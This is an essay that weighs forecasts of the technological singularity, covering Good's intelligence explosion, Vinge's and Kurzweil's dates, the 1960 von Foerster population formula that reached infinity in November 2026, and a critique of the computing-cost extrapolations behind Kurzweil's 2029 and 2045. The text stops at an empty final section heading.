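# Forecasts of the technological singularity and the evidence for and against them

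## What a forecast of the singularity predicts

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology begins to change faster than people can follow or foresee. Most people who expect it think that machines more intelligent than humans will bring it about. Forecasters have been putting dates on it for more than sixty years, and a few of those dates have passed. Whether a forecast came true depends on what its author meant by "singularity", a word people use loosely. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings and sorts the main ones into three groups: accelerating change, a limit on prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

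### Three meanings of the word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), who had known him for 25 years, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam summarized the conversation in a single sentence, which gave no date and did not mention thinking machines. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, credited von Neumann with the idea that progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating, which does not necessarily mean that it was exponential.

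The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

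Much of this argument follows from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything must beat them at machine design. The definition does not establish how large each improvement would be or how long each round would take, and the process would level off if the gains shrank fast enough. How capable a machine must be to start the process is also an open question. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a lecture from six years before the date usually given for the paper, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one.

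Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, cared most about how the singularity would limit what people could know. In a 1983 *Omni* column, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction entry *Singularity*, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He was writing partly as a novelist, complaining that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back, or the world would not be intelligible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

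Vinge attributed the break to the arrival of minds greater than human ones. He noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, and he argued that without superhuman intellect the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Besides AI programs, he listed three other routes to a superhuman mind: large computer networks together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might never reach a human insight in a thousand years.

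Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of the singularity, gave the word a third meaning. His singularity is a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and that completes the merger of people with their machines. He wrote that afterwards there would be no distinction between human and machine. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides what lies inside from an outside observer. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people can still infer something useful about what lies beyond, although doing so is difficult.

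### How the meanings come apart

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who counts himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion, argued that these three claims can be treated as descriptions of one event only in their mild versions. A person can consistently believe that technological progress speeds up further progress, that minds better than ours would make a strange future, and that smarter minds could make still smarter ones. The bold versions contradict each other. If progress follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise dating, then the future after superhuman intelligence is not absolutely unpredictable. And if each gain in intelligence sets off more than one further gain of similar size, progress will leave the old curve. In Yudkowsky's example, a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human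 AI contradicts both Vinge and Good.

Kurzweil had done something very similar two years earlier, when he wrote that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. His chapter does include Good's loop, in which machines read and rewrite their own designs in a cycle that speeds up until unaided people cannot follow it. But he expects the loop to continue the existing trend after human brains become too slow to sustain it, rather than break it.

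In an October 2024 interview included in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a set of transcripts, X Prize founder Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil whether he believed in an intelligence explosion, with AI improving itself into a sudden takeoff. Kurzweil answered "No, but it's going to be exponential", and spoke of a "slow school" of the singularity. The most widely quoted date for the singularity therefore comes from someone who rejects the sudden takeoff that many readers take the word to mean. An intelligence explosion in 2035, for example, would confirm Good's argument and count against Kurzweil's forecast of steady exponential growth.

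The strong claim about prediction is the weakest of the three as stated. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. But a spectator who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will beat an amateur. Vinge's limit therefore seems to apply much more to the details of a later world than to its broad outline, and Vinge makes several guesses about that outline in his own essay.

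### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Many forecasts that newspapers report as dates for the singularity are dates for something earlier, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but the test for it varies between speakers and over time. In 2005 Kurzweil expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In the 2024 interview he still gave 2029, but for a much harder test, which requires a machine to equal or better any human at anything a human can do.

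AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could match skilled professionals at most desk work and still not qualify because it cannot repair a roof, or because using it for the repair would cost more than hiring a roofer. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field, which is roughly what Good meant by ultraintelligence. A machine slightly better and cheaper than people at every task would qualify as HLMI but not as superintelligence.

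To turn a date for one of these into a date for another, a forecaster has to assume how quickly AI moves between them, and these assumptions differ enormously. Vinge had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Diamandis questioned this gap because AI seemed to be doubling in power every few months. Kurzweil replied, according to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, that machines at and somewhat beyond human level amplify what we can do, much as having more humans would, but that the singularity won't come until people have merged with AI and expanded their own intelligence a millionfold. The 2045 forecast will be hard to check because there is no agreed unit for measuring that expansion.

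Machine intelligence could also seem to jump from below human level to far above it without any acceleration. Sandberg put a sketch by Yudkowsky into simple algebra, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, a + bt. Observers are bad at telling one subhuman level from another, so they notice almost no progress for a long time. They report a leap when the line crosses the narrow band between an ordinary person and a brilliant one, so their surprise alone is poor evidence about which curve a technology is following.

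### Three growth curves

To extrapolate a date, a forecaster has to assume a growth curve. Let A be the quantity measured, whether population, computing power per dollar or the ability of AI systems, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it grows. The constant k sets the pace, and A₀ is the starting value of A.

With **exponential growth** the speed is proportional to the size already reached:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

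The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69 divided by k. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of an economy that grows by 3% a year and so doubles roughly every 23 years. A is finite on every date, however distant.

With **hyperbolic growth** the speed rises more than in proportion:

dA/dt = kA^n, with n greater than 1

When n is 2, the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where the formula goes to infinity. This is a mathematical singularity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 25 years, the next two take 12.5 and 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

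**Logistic growth**, the S-curve, has a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows toward zero.

All three quantities in the table start at 1 and initially grow by about 2% a year. The hyperbolic one has n = 2, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 5.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
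|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 2.33 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 3.76 | 7.39 | none |
| 200 | 4.87 | 54.60 | none |

For ten years the curves stay within 3% of one another, which is less than the error in many historical statistics. The percentage growth rate is k for the exponential, kA^(n−1) for the hyperbola and k(1 − A/K) for the logistic, so the three separate only once A has moved well away from its starting value. A logistic process at 1% of its ceiling grows just 1% more slowly than an exponential with the same k. Real forecasters face a harder problem than the table suggests, because they must also estimate k, n and K from the same short run of data. A good fit to the past is therefore compatible both with a curve that reaches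 infinity in year 50 and with one that levels off at 5. To choose between them, a forecaster needs some reason to expect that the feedback will strengthen or that a ceiling is near.

Kurzweil expects exponential growth to last because new technologies replace old ones. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he granted that each technology follows an S-curve but argued that a cascade of such curves keeps the overall trend exponential. This argument requires a successor to be ready each time a technology levels off. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2006, writing that anyone who extends such a trend must check that the technologies behind it are available and will not saturate.

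Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes the speed of growth as a function f(A) and adds up the time needed for each small step upward, which is the integral of 1/f(A). If the total is finite as A goes to infinity, there is a singularity. For f(A) = A log(A), the total is infinite, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Kurzweil's own claim of "double" exponential growth in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, describes the same kind of growth, so it does not imply a date at which computing becomes infinite.

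Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models does. The modelers expect the formula to stop matching reality before its infinite date, as limits it leaves out take effect. A hyperbola could still correctly describe an enormous rise up to that point. But its infinite date is then the latest the formula could hold, and a forecaster who offers it as the date of a real event needs a further argument.

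An exponential does not even give a date of that kind, because it has no point where growth turns explosive. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach such a point, which he called the "knee of the curve", and he said in a talk in March 2025 that we are at the knee now. But moving along an exponential by a fixed time multiplies every value by the same factor, which has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis, so the apparent bend depends on where the chart stops. Year 100 in the table is the highest point on a hundred-year chart, but on a two-hundred-year chart it is at less than a seventh of the full height.

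In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly made a related complaint about Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between great events. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil replied that extending the chart to the present is invalid because its time axis is logarithmic. He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that its effect on the world changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, a few thousand scientists noticed. Growth from 10 million to 80 million had the same shape but changed the world far more. This is a fair answer, but it means that the knee is not a feature of the curve. The turning point becomes a level of A at which society starts to feel the consequences, and a forecaster has to find that level from evidence about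 society.

Felten doubted that hyperbolic growth has much to do with the real world, since virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments under the Princeton CITP post. He wrote that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods the growth of almost every measure of human output has sped up, and that annual population growth rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He did not expect growth rates to keep rising for ever.

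## The 1960 formula that named 13 November 2026

The rise in population growth rates that Christiano cited had already led to a forecast with an exact date in 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, made it with two of his students. They fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population, and the curve went to infinity late in 2026. Their forecast was about population, not intelligent machines. Later writers applied the same mathematics to economic output and eventually to AI systems.

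### How the authors derived the date

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, which produces a logistic curve. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that humans may escape this because they can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. If a bigger coalition plays that game better, the growth rate rises with the population.

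They wrote the growth rate as a power of the population, N, and let the data settle the power. A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, after they had thrown out those that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit then yielded

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. With an exponent so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to N, which is hyperbolic growth with n close to 2. To get the annual growth rate at any date, divide 0.99 by the number of years left. In 1960, with 67 years left, that gives 1.5%.

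The exact day was partly a joke. The authors put a margin of 5.5 years on either side of their date, and even without the margin, 2026.87 covers a span of three or four days. That span includes Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. Von Foerster had trained as a magician. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found that the authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then changed this to "be squeezed". Von Foerster did not expect a literally infinite population, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* But the paper also made a practical proposal to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, since nobody wanted shorter lives.

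To show that the curve was stable, von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used it, with the evidence of his own day, to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about 10 years. Each error is between roughly a seventh and a quarter of the time that was then left, so the relative precision improved only modestly in more than a thousand years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proved a related result for a model of AI progress in which improvements arrive at random. Even if every parameter of that model is known, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time does not vanish as the explosion approaches.

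### How the forecast held up

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. Two years later, Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that events would prove the prediction unreliable in record time (quoted in The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). But he was wrong, and the economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* in October 2026 that hyperbolic growth consistently did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

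The table compares the formula with actual population. The counts up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the growth rates are annual averages for the decade after each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth by formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.92% | 1.86% |
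| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.38% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | – | – |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | – | – |

For more than thirty years, the formula underestimated world population. MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says that population began to fall below the formula's predictions around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that population was still above them in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994, so close to the true figure that whether population was above or below it depends on which estimate is used. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

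The population's growth rate fell below the formula's about twenty years before the total did. The population grew considerably faster than the formula required in the 1960s, slightly more slowly in the 1970s, and much more slowly in the 1980s. The lead from the 1960s kept the total above the formula's prediction until the 1990s. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, which the cybernetics researcher Stuart Umpleby lists on his website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". That was true of the total, but the feedback that was supposed to drive it had already stopped.

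Falling birth rates explain most of the break. The economic demographer Dean Spears, interviewed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), said that the population boom came from better nutrition, sanitation and medicine keeping more children alive, not from people having more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Education and paid work for women, contraception and the move to cities also lowered birth rates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen put the peak of population growth in the early 1960s, so the authors published their law of ever faster growth just before growth began to slow. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut they had asked for, although it came mostly from families' choices rather than the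 central control they imagined.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. Even if the date is moved 5.5 years later, the full margin of error, the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020. So the claim that the population would follow this curve to its end is false, and this was clear long before November 2026.

The world's population did grow faster and faster until the 1960s, so the formula's failure does not show that growth never accelerated. Because the formula does not include machines, the passing of its date is hardly evidence about when, or whether, AI will exceed human intelligence.

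### Replacing people with output

The coalitions in the 1960 paper were little more than a suggestive picture. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a proper mechanism in 1993, in two steps. First, an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology will improve at a rate proportional to the population:

growth rate of A = g × p

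Here A is the level of technology, p the population and g the research productivity of one person. Second, following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that technology limits population. When incomes rise above subsistence, people have more surviving children until the extra mouths bring incomes back down. With a fixed amount of land, population then grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, where 1 − α is the share of output that goes to land. If that share is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Together the two steps give

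growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

This is a hyperbola again, because more people have more ideas and the ideas feed more people.

Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population over most of history. This alone adds little to von Foerster's fit, because any theory that leads to the same equation would fit the data equally well. Kremer's comparison of societies that had no contact with one another is better evidence for the mechanism. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth, as expected if people are the source of ideas.

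The fuller version of the model can also account for the break. If population takes time to catch up with technology, incomes rise slowly, and if people choose smaller families once they are rich enough, population growth eventually slows. Better technology then no longer leads to a larger population, though more people can still produce more ideas.

After that break, world output became a more natural quantity to extrapolate than population. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Because of the shocks, output reaches infinity at a different time in each simulation, so the model gives a range of dates, with the median around the middle of this century. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the growth process is unstable, and did not expect output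 to become infinite.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) had already interpreted a similar series differently, describing history from prehistory to the present as a sequence of growth modes, each roughly exponential. Output doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunters, about every 900 years among farmers, and in recent decades about every 15 years in the industrial economy. Each change of mode therefore multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 280. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

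The single hyperbola and Hanson's growth modes look much alike on a chart of the last ten thousand years, because in both of them bigger economies grow faster. Within an era, though, a hyperbola has to keep accelerating, while a growth mode can run at a steady pace for a long time before something replaces it. Hanson's model better fits the fairly steady growth of world output since 1950. But it includes only two earlier jumps from which to guess the size and timing of a third, and no explanation of what would cause it.

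### Objections to fitting one curve to all of history

Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, so any figure for it is an estimate. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for that year and 187 million for the year 1000, whereas Kremer's table has 170 million and 265 million. The 7% deviation in the 1960 paper therefore measures how well the curve matched the estimates collected for the paper, and is much weaker evidence of how well it matched the real population.

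Later studies provide few independent checks because they share sources. Kremer took most of his pre-twentieth-century figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 compilation. The economic historian Angus Maddison, who built one of the main series of world output, drew heavily on the same compilation for the years before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document to the book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson's output series comes from the economist Brad DeLong, who took his population figures from Kremer.

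Another problem is that the output figures depend on population estimates. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong, 1998) tried two methods of estimating incomes before 1820. One assumes a constant relationship between population growth and output per person, which Hanson notes seems to hold for incomes observed between about 1850 and 1950. DeLong extended this relationship back into prehistory, so a century with faster population growth automatically gets a higher income. If population growth accelerates, so will estimated income, and total output, which is population multiplied by income per person, will accelerate even more. A hyperbola in these figures therefore largely repeats the population hyperbola and can't count as separate confirmation. DeLong's other method gave very similar totals, but it used the same population estimates.

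Even if we accept the estimates, they don't follow one smooth law. In Kremer's table, the population grew by 0.14% a year around 500 BCE, when it stood at 100 million. By the year 1 it had reached 170 million but was growing by only 0.06% a year, and between 200 and 400 CE it did not grow at all. In an example from Birchenall, reported by Nautilus, an observer in 200 BCE extends the trend of the preceding Neolithic era, the age of early farming, and expects the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. The example weakens the 1960 claim about Charlemagne and Napoleon, who both lived in the period used to fit the formula.

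In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was at first slow and exponential, gradually became faster than exponential, and turned hyperbolic only around 1700, with the fitted curve reaching infinity in 2030. The hyperbola therefore rests on about three centuries of data, which include the one-off fall in death rates that Spears described. This makes the evidence for a single law of growth weak, although hardly anyone doubts that the population grew far faster in the twentieth century than in antiquity.

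Productivity growth since the Second World War is also evidence against the simplest form of the theory. The world's population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so by Kremer's equation technology should have been improving more than twice as fast by 1990. Kremer discusses the economist Charles Jones's objection that productivity growth stayed constant or fell after the war. Jones explained this by arguing that each percentage gain in technology becomes harder to achieve as technology advances.

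Kremer showed that population growth could have accelerated in the past even if ideas were getting harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to the level of technology, instead of a fixed percentage, the population's growth rate is proportional to about the two-thirds power of population, and the formula still goes to infinity at a finite date. The growing number of people outweighed the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Once population stops rising in response to new technology, that difficulty ends the acceleration.

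### Whether AI could restore the feedback

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) wrote in *1960* that the singularity was "cancelled" that year, because afterwards growing wealth no longer led to more people, and therefore more researchers. AI might restore this link and bring acceleration back by turning money directly into researchers. If a machine can do a scientist's work, a company can use its profits to run more copies, whereas people tend to have smaller families as they become richer.

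The same approach fits into equations economists already use. Ord treats AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so better software immediately increases AI labour, even on the same chips. This can bring back hyperbolic growth despite Jones's diminishing returns, if the extra labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Machine workers could also avoid a biological limit on the original forecast. Demographers objected in the 1960s that the population could not double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy, as The Week recounts. They were right, but the formula did not predict such a short doubling time until 2025, long after it had failed for other reasons. More generally, Ord argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks toward zero. A human generation takes more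 than twenty years. Copying a program may take minutes, but training a better one takes longer, and new chips need factories and power stations.

"Multiplied at will" is therefore too strong for machine workers, which are easy to copy only while there is spare hardware to run them on. They would also have to replace researchers almost completely, since any step that still needed a person would again depend on the supply of people. These conditions concern AI and its hardware, so someone can accept them without trusting any estimate of ancient populations. But then the old curve can't supply the date, because von Foerster's constants describe how fast human populations grew, not how fast companies can build chips or improve software.

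## Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He bases both dates on a chart of how much computing a dollar buys. For the first date, he extends the trend until $1,000 buys as much computing as one human brain performs, then adds about a decade for software. For the second, he extends it until the computing done by machines far exceeds that of all human brains combined.

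### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected the trend to last because engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so each generation arrives sooner. He argued that people also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. He regards biological evolution as an earlier case of the same process, which he can measure best in information technology.

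Kurzweil's main evidence in 2001 was the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, from the tabulators of the 1890 US census to personal computers. His points curved upward on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line, because the growth was speeding up. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2000. The trend had continued through five successive technologies, the latest being the integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

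He also wrote down a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Combining them gives dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially and multiplies the second equation, the growth rate becomes abN and rises exponentially too. This is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil claims for computing. (He made a slip in solving the equations, and the formula he printed grows as the exponential of t², which is slower. The curve he fitted to the data is a real double exponential, so his dates do not depend on the slip.)

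The model's result depends almost entirely on the second equation, which assumes that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which knowledge grows, however much engineers already know. If discoveries get harder to make, growth slows. For example, if the rate were proportional to the square root of computing power, knowledge would grow only with the square of time. Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, growth would be hyperbolic. He assumed these exponents rather than measuring them, so the model shows how accelerating returns could work but gives little reason to believe that they will continue.

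### From cheap computing to 2029

In the March 2025 talk in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the same money, adjusted for inflation, now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computing as it did in 1939. The number of doublings in that gain is

log₂(7.5 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 56

Over 86 years, this makes one doubling about every 18 months.

Kurzweil is inconsistent about the endpoint. In a 2024 TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he started from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and ended with half a trillion for a new Nvidia chip, a gain of roughly 75 quadrillion times. On Science Friday he again claimed 75 quadrillion, but his endpoint of 135 billion calculations gives only 19 quadrillion. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* he put the gain at 20 quadrillion. The fourfold discrepancy amounts to two doublings out of 56, so it hardly changes the average.

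Kurzweil next estimates the computing power of a brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he scaled up from programs that reproduce what one part of the brain does. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement, with about 10⁸ calculations a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. A model of the regions that locate sounds gave an estimate of 10¹⁴. Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He allowed 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind, which might require simulating the parts of individual neurons.

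These figures are based on the assumption that the simulated brain regions are typical of the rest and that the simulations left out nothing important. Other estimates vary widely. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be necessary.

Personal computers in 2005 performed somewhat more than 10⁹ calculations a second, and Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ by 2025. He brought the date forward to around 2020 because chips designed for repetitive tasks could do much more per dollar and people could pool the idle computers on the internet.

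Kurzweil extrapolated his hardware date from a curve, then added about a decade for the software that thinking also requires, but that decade was a guess. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he had already named 2029 as the year by which people would largely have mastered the software of intelligence. He expected the most useful ideas to come from reverse engineering the brain, and argued that brain scanners and databases were also improving exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. Doubling a scanner's resolution also does not double neuroscientists' understanding of the brain.

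Each factor of two in the error of the brain estimate shifts the hardware date by one doubling time. An error of a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, or 15 years if each takes 18 months. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. In 2005 he wrote that a thousandfold gain would take about eight years, because he expected doubling times of less than ten months.

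The table starts from the figure Kurzweil gave in his TED talk, half a trillion calculations per dollar in 2024, which is 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. It assumes this figure doubles every 18 months.

| Calculations per second | Whose estimate | Year in which $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Kurzweil, 2024 | about 2020 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | about 2025 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | about 2030 |
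| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, for copying a mind | about 2045 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | about 2055 |

In 2005, Kurzweil forecast that around 2020, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. In 2024, it bought about a twentieth of that. His 2024 book uses a lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ calculations per second. By that estimate, $1,000 already bought five times the brain's capacity. The lower estimate is defensible because it was at the bottom of his 2005 range, but using it also turns a missed forecast into a successful one.

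The choice of $1,000 is also arbitrary. It suits a forecast about personal computers, but the first human-level AI could cost far more. A company that spends $100 million can buy 100,000 times as much computing power, which puts it 25 years ahead of a person with $1,000 if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2011 without bringing anyone close to human-level AI, so for more than a decade the missing part was software, or the money and data to train it.

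### Why 2045

For the second date Kurzweil compared a year's production of computers with the whole of humanity. In the early 2030s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. This is a billion times $1,000, so one year's production would come to

10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil estimated that ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, perform 10²⁶ in total. He did not consider matching that total a profound enough expansion of intelligence to call the singularity. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's production of computing would exceed all human intelligence a billion times over, so he set the date at 2045.

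AI Impacts saw no reason why the singularity should come when computers exceed human brains a billionfold, rather than when the two are equal in the early 2030s. A billionfold excess might serve as an upper limit, a level by which something dramatic should surely have happened. AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all living human brains, when he should count every computer in use. This matters less, since most computers last only a few years.

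The growth he assumed is a bigger problem. To go from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, computing per dollar would have to double about 30 times in some 13 years, or every five months. Kurzweil also gave a higher starting figure of 10²⁰, for specialized chips and pooled computers, but computing per dollar would still have to double every eight months. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he says it doubles about every 16 months. At that pace, starting from the 2024 chip, $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ until about 2074. With his newer, lower estimate of the brain's computing capacity, the billionfold excess would come in about 2065. A tenfold rise in yearly spending would bring it forward another four or five years.

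The 2005 calculation therefore no longer gives 2045 when up-to-date figures are used. Kurzweil has kept the date but now describes the event differently. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the 2024 book the gain is "millions-fold". For the 2030s, he expects the nonbiological part of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. In March 2025 he repeated the millionfold figure he had given Diamandis and called the forecast conservative. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report published by ma.hu in September, says he still forecasts 2029, 2045 and a millionfold gain.

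The millionfold increase is much easier to reach if it refers only to hardware. A million brains at 10¹⁴ calculations a second each need 10²⁰ calculations a second. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, that will cost less than $4,000 in 2045, in today's dollars. But owning that much computing power would not make someone a million times more intelligent, just as renting a large data centre today does not make someone proportionally cleverer. Kurzweil's forecast requires the machine to work as part of the person's mind, which depends on the brain interfaces he expects in the 2030s. Trends in computing prices cannot predict when those interfaces will arrive.

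### Whether computing has kept to the curve

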